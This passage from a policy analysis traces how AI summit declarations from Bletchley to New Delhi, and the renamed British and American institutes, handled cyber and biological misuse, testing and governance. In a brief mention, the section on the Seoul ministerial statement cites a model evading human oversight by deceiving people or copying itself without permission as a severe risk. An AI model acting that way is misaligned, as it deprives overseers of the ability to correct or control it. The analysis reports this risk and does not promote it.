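Mozilla continued to argue for restraint in March 2024, when it joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, in a letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

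### Was the Declaration too weak?

Other critics wanted governments to do much more about misuse. Bengio and the other scientists, from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere, had met near Oxford in October 2023, and published their statement the day before the summit. According to CHAI, they wanted governments to:

- require people to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies
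- have independent auditors check frontier developers' security and the safety of their models
- set "red lines", and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies

Critics also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The governments at Bletchley did not agree to require any of these measures.

Four signatories worked at Chinese institutions. They included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Yi Zeng, who chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances. Meyer, citing the Financial Times, notes that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed, and that their proposals were stricter than both the Declaration and Biden's executive order. He adds that the proposals were not China's official position.

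The proposal to shut down every copy of a system is hard to combine with open release, because nobody can reliably find all the copies of a published model. A government that wanted to keep the option of a shutdown would probably have to stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models, which is what many supporters of openness feared.

Some summit participants were also willing to go further than the Declaration. At the roundtable on loss of control, they discussed greater restrictions on frontier AI and "potentially even a pause" in some of its development, according to the UK government's summary. They thought current models posed no existential risk.

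Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said the Declaration would have no real impact on regulation, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. She said the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and the G7 code all had more substance.

Sunak replied that governments should understand AI before rushing to regulate it. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* points out that binding rules were not among the summit's goals. Before the meeting, the UK government had described it as "only the beginning of a global process". These are fair answers to someone who expected a treaty, but they do not explain how governments would deal with a dangerous model in the meantime.

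Supporters thought the agreement itself was valuable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called it "an important step forward" in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). He told ITPro that the real test would be whether countries cooperated on concrete measures afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, described the summit as "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement". However, it wrongly credited China, Brazil, India and Indonesia with joining a commitment to test models before release, when they had agreed only to the Declaration. Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar, chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, so the think tank was not an entirely outside observer.

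Bengio supported the summit but also wanted developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before they trained or released a model. He agreed to lead a report on the state of the science, which the UK government announced at the end of the meeting. The report could help governments decide whether stricter measures were justified.

### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had questioned Hogarth before the summit, published *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024. It had heard from 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. The report covers British policy as a whole rather than the Declaration, but it addresses all four complaints.

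The committee partly accepted the complaint about present harms. It found that the government had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and it wanted better protection against discrimination and bias. It also wanted the government to do more for British business, which the unions had not asked for. The committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated but described AI-assisted cyber attacks, terrorism and disinformation as immediate risks. It thought the government was right to worry about misuse and should act faster.

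The committee also took catastrophic risks seriously, defining them as those involving more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. It thought these unlikely within three years but could not rule them out, and it was concerned that there were no agreed warning signs.

The complaint about large companies received the strongest support. The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy. It also wanted more transparency in AISI and the technology department. According to WiredGov, Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, raised regulatory capture and limited competition again in May 2024, after the government had responded.

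The committee avoided taking a side on open models. It accepted that they improved access and competition but might spread dangerous capabilities beyond anyone's control, and it asked for a rapid review of the security implications. Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee* reports that Stowell said the government should not favour either open or closed technology.

The committee agreed that voluntary commitments were too weak for the most dangerous models. It called relying on promises from a few firms "naïve" and recommended mandatory safety tests. But it did not want broad new laws immediately, and gave examples of one law that came too early and another that came too late. An 1865 Act required someone to walk in front of motorcars with a red flag, which soon looked absurd. Seatbelts existed by 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

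### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Calling misuse a remote risk has become harder to defend since Anthropic reported a spying campaign in 2025. That campaign does not settle whether the summit displaced work on present harms. After Bletchley, the EU passed its AI Act, which includes rules against discrimination, so at least one major government still acted on such harms.

The evidence on whether voluntary commitments were enough is mixed. Kak's warning that they were fragile looks stronger now that Trump has revoked Biden's reporting requirements. But the summit may have had useful effects in China without binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts the presence of leading Chinese AI figures at Bletchley among the steps that led to the China AI Safety and Development Association. Chinese experts have also continued to warn about extreme risks, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance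 from China* (2026) documents.

There is less evidence that Bletchley helped the largest companies. AISI found that open-source models had moved closer to the leading commercial ones, which suggests that the summit did not stop others from catching up technically. This is little evidence about market power, though, since a company can dominate cloud computing or chips without having the only good model. Kak was still pressing governments for public oversight in September 2025, when she told the UN General Assembly that she supported an independent scientific panel on AI (Kak, 2025, *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Gives Remarks Before the UN General Assembly*).

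The argument that open models add little risk is weaker for cyber attacks than it was in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions seem less likely to hold now that models can complete long attacks on simulated networks and open models follow the best closed ones within months.

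The later biology trials compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones. But most participants in the computer-based trial reported little difficulty with the models' safeguards. If closed models are that easy to misuse, an open model of the same ability adds little further risk. The difference in risk would grow if companies strengthened their safeguards.

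## Did later summit statements keep the cyber and biological emphasis?

After Bletchley, only the biological emphasis continued, and it lasted for one more summit. In May 2024, ministers in Seoul wrote of "chemical or biological weapons", which is much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's "biotechnology", but did not mention cyber attacks. The statements from Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 mention neither biological weapons nor cyber attacks. Meanwhile, the British and American governments told their testing institutes to concentrate on both cyber and biological risks.

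| Document | Misuse domains | Weapons | Testing | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cybersecurity and biotechnology | None | Developers are responsible for safety, including through testing | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | None | None | Support for AI safety institutes | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological | External evaluations, and thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU |
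| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | None | None | Risk assessment before release, against each company's own thresholds | 16 companies at first |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | None | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | None | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, on an early list |

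### Seoul

South Korea and the UK co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reproduces the texts that governments agreed there. Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science on the first day, and ministers from a larger group of countries adopted a longer statement the next day.

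The leaders represented the same ten countries that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley. They did not mention misuse, and described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". In the annex, they planned a network of institutes that might share information about models and build evaluations together.

The ministers were far more specific, recognising that a frontier model could pose "severe risks" if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. The explicit mention of chemical weapons settled one ambiguity in the Bletchley Declaration, which covered an ordinary nerve agent only through the words "domains such as".

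In other ways the Seoul wording is narrower. It covers only weapons, which leaves out accidents, and only non-state actors, whereas the Bletchley Declaration did not specify who might commit misuse. A government laboratory that used a chatbot to improve a nerve agent would fall outside the Seoul sentence, but the treaties that the ministers cited next would still cover it.

The ministers cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. They affirmed the importance of acting consistently with these agreements and the resolution "in accordance with each state's obligations". That qualification suited Israel, which signed the statement but is not a party to the biological weapons treaty. The Bletchley Declaration had not mentioned either treaty or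 the resolution.

The ministerial statement does not mention cyber attacks. The only attacks it mentions are "malicious adversarial attacks" on AI models themselves, in discussing how robust safeguards are. Its other example of a severe risk is a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement therefore keeps both of the UK's categories from 2023, misuse and loss of control, but only one of the two domains of misuse.

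No government has publicly explained the omission. One plausible reason is that treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons, so ministers could borrow language that most of their governments had long accepted. There was no equivalent ban on cyber attacks, and several signatories conduct cyber operations themselves.

The ministers went further than the Bletchley governments on testing. They recognised that they had an increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries, much as the smaller group had in the testing statement. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a first agreement to develop shared thresholds, but the ministers themselves stated only "the ambition of developing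 proposals" before the next summit, in France.

Brazil, China and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the ministerial statement, while Mexico and New Zealand signed the statement but were not among the original 28. The UK press release says that China attended in person and joined that day's safety discussions, but does not explain why it did not sign. Without China, the most specific summit wording on weapons lacks the support of one of the two leading AI powers.

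### The companies' promises in Seoul

Sixteen companies made separate promises, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, also accepted obligations on severe risks, although its government did not sign at the summit. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

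Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. It would assess a model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or release the model. These commitments closely follow the procedure that the UK had described in *Emerging processes*. They are the firmest promise in any of the summit documents, though they were voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds.

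The companies did not name biology or cyber attacks in their commitments. They mentioned cybersecurity only as something they would invest in to prevent the theft of unreleased models. A company could therefore meet the wording with a framework that barely covered one of the Bletchley domains, as long as it addressed other severe risks.

The companies' commitments also defined frontier AI as general-purpose models only. They therefore did not cover biological design tools, which the Bletchley Declaration's definition could include, although ministers named biological weapons as a severe risk the next day.

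### Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. The copy of the leaders' statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada contains none of the words "misuse", "cyber", "biological", "weapon" or "testing". The signatories' priorities were access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation.

Bletchley had named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation in one sentence, but the Paris statement kept only disinformation. Its one short paragraph on the earlier summits commends the role of Bletchley and Seoul in advancing cooperation on safety and notes the "voluntary commitments launched there". It then promises to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which broadly means disinformation.

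The Paris statement also did not mention any proposals on thresholds, which ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then. A note included in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". That limit does not explain the change, because Bletchley and Seoul had covered misuse by civilians under the same approach.

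The Paris leaders' statement did not put significant emphasis on frontier risks, although The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that did. That description may fit some of the events around the meeting. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports that side events discussed frontier risks, particularly loss of control, and that many civil society groups were extremely disappointed with the final text. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, urged countries not to sign it. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected that the statement did not build on "the safety commitments of previous summits", according to Computer Weekly.

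Twenty-two of the 28 Bletchley countries signed, including China and Brazil. The other six were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Why the UK and the United States did not sign

LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a Downing Street spokesman, who said that day that Britain had not signed because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". He denied that Britain was following the Americans, saying "This isn't about the US."

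In a letter to Lord Effingham that July, Twycross (2025), a government minister in the House of Lords, repeated both objections almost word for word. She added that the UK had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity was therefore still a subject of diplomacy in Paris, though the leaders left it out of their main statement.

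The government did not say which national security questions it meant. It probably meant biological weapons and cyber attacks, judging by what the UK had argued since 2023 and what it announced about its own institute three days later. According to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS, an American business news site, a British government source complained of specific language that the UK could not amend. The report does not identify the language, so it might have concerned governance rather than security.

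Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest account of the American position in his speech to the summit on 11 February. He told the other leaders that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which was the theme of the 2023 meeting (Spectator transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025).

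Vance described a policy and did not go through the statement's wording. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, reports him saying that the policy did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". He also cautioned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI, as Stancy (2025) reported for Fox News in *'Deregulatory flavor'*. A year later, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, summarized the speech for the White House as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

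Britain refused to sign because it wanted more about national security, while the United States objected to the direction of AI policy in general and to heavy regulation in particular. A stronger passage on biological weapons might have helped to satisfy Britain, but it is not clear that it would have addressed Vance's objections.

### New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit produced the broadest agreement of the series and the least specific about harm. The full declaration, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is organised around access to AI, economic growth, science, skills, energy efficiency, social empowerment and "secure and trusted AI". It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", or refer to Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

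In its short passage on security, the participants recognised the importance of "security in AI systems", technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures", and said that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important. This wording would cover a hospital protecting its diagnostic software from tampering, but does not clearly cover someone using a chatbot to attack the hospital. The closest the declaration comes to testing is a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries can adapt.

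The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed this declaration. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The Week had earlier counted 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, so the number seems to have grown after the summit. Of the original Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list.

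The United States' support for the New Delhi declaration was consistent with its refusal in Paris. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The declaration proposes very little governance. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the participants mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects without promising to join them.

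The UK's endorsement of the New Delhi statement is harder to reconcile with the reasons it gave for not signing in Paris a year earlier. One reason was that the Paris statement neglected national security, but the New Delhi text neglected it at least as much. The UK may have objected more to the Paris statement's lack of clarity about global governance, or it may have decided that staying out of a second summit declaration would achieve nothing. It is unclear from the government's public explanations which was the case.

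### Other meetings in 2026

No multilateral text from the summer of 2026 restored the Bletchley wording. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main meetings for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. At the G7 summit in France in June, leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Their other discussions of AI dealt mainly with supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. They did not refer to the Hiroshima Process, whose 2023 code of conduct had covered chemical, biological and cyber risks.

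In July, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and invited all 193 member states. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four themes. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, whereas most other groups put safety first. This difference helps to explain why safety had become less prominent in texts that governments negotiate.

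The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in June on a "pro-growth approach" to AI, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to set up a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. At the Shanghai conference that month, China's National Development and Reform Commission also released a plan for AI cooperation that covers security governance along with seven other areas. But the United States and China were now gathering partners separately, so a summit is less likely to produce new shared language on cyber or biological misuse.

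### New names for the British and American institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, took the new name as evidence that other countries were moving away from safety debates, as Vance wanted.

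The new remit, by contrast, emphasises misuse. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and gave cyber attacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons as its leading examples. It added crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. It removed work on bias and freedom of speech, although bias and discrimination had been among the four priorities in AISI's founding remit.

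The institute continued some work outside its new headline focus, including research on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers some effects on society, such as how well models persuade people about politics. The change was mostly in emphasis, and it brought the institute closer to the short list of harms the UK had chosen for Bletchley.

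On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Yet he kept the institute's role in voluntary testing and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The first two closely match the areas named in the Bletchley Declaration, cybersecurity and biotechnology.

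Lutnick also directed CAISI to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, and to oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome for American companies. These tasks had little to do with Bletchley. The new description of the institute's work omitted harm to individual rights, which had been among the earlier institute's concerns.

Testing continued after the institute was renamed CAISI. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, Tanner and colleagues report. But they found it unclear how this work would fit with President Trump's June 2026 order, which invites developers to give the government early access to some models. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent body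 only a consultative role.

### From the "State of the Science" to the International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that the UK commissioned at Bletchley consistently covered cyber and biological misuse. The chair's statement of 2 November 2023 called it a "State of the Science" report and named Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, where ministers noted its publication and looked forward to the final version. The final version came out in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. The leaders' statement there did not mention it, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio's team had published earlier in the same month as the declaration.

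The 2026 report places biological and cyber misuse together under malicious use, without ranking one above the other. That category also covers manipulation and criminal uses such as fraud, while the report treats malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society separately. It describes different evidence for the two risks. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyber attacks, though the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more. The concern about biological and chemical weapons rests more on what models can do in tests. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This is close to the position in the UK's 2023 papers, but the evidence on both risks is now better.

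Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Participants in a Brookings discussion that month saw the two reports as converging on common problems, including biosecurity and cyber attacks. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a similar list of risks. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to assessing four in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet legally binding duties under the AI Act.
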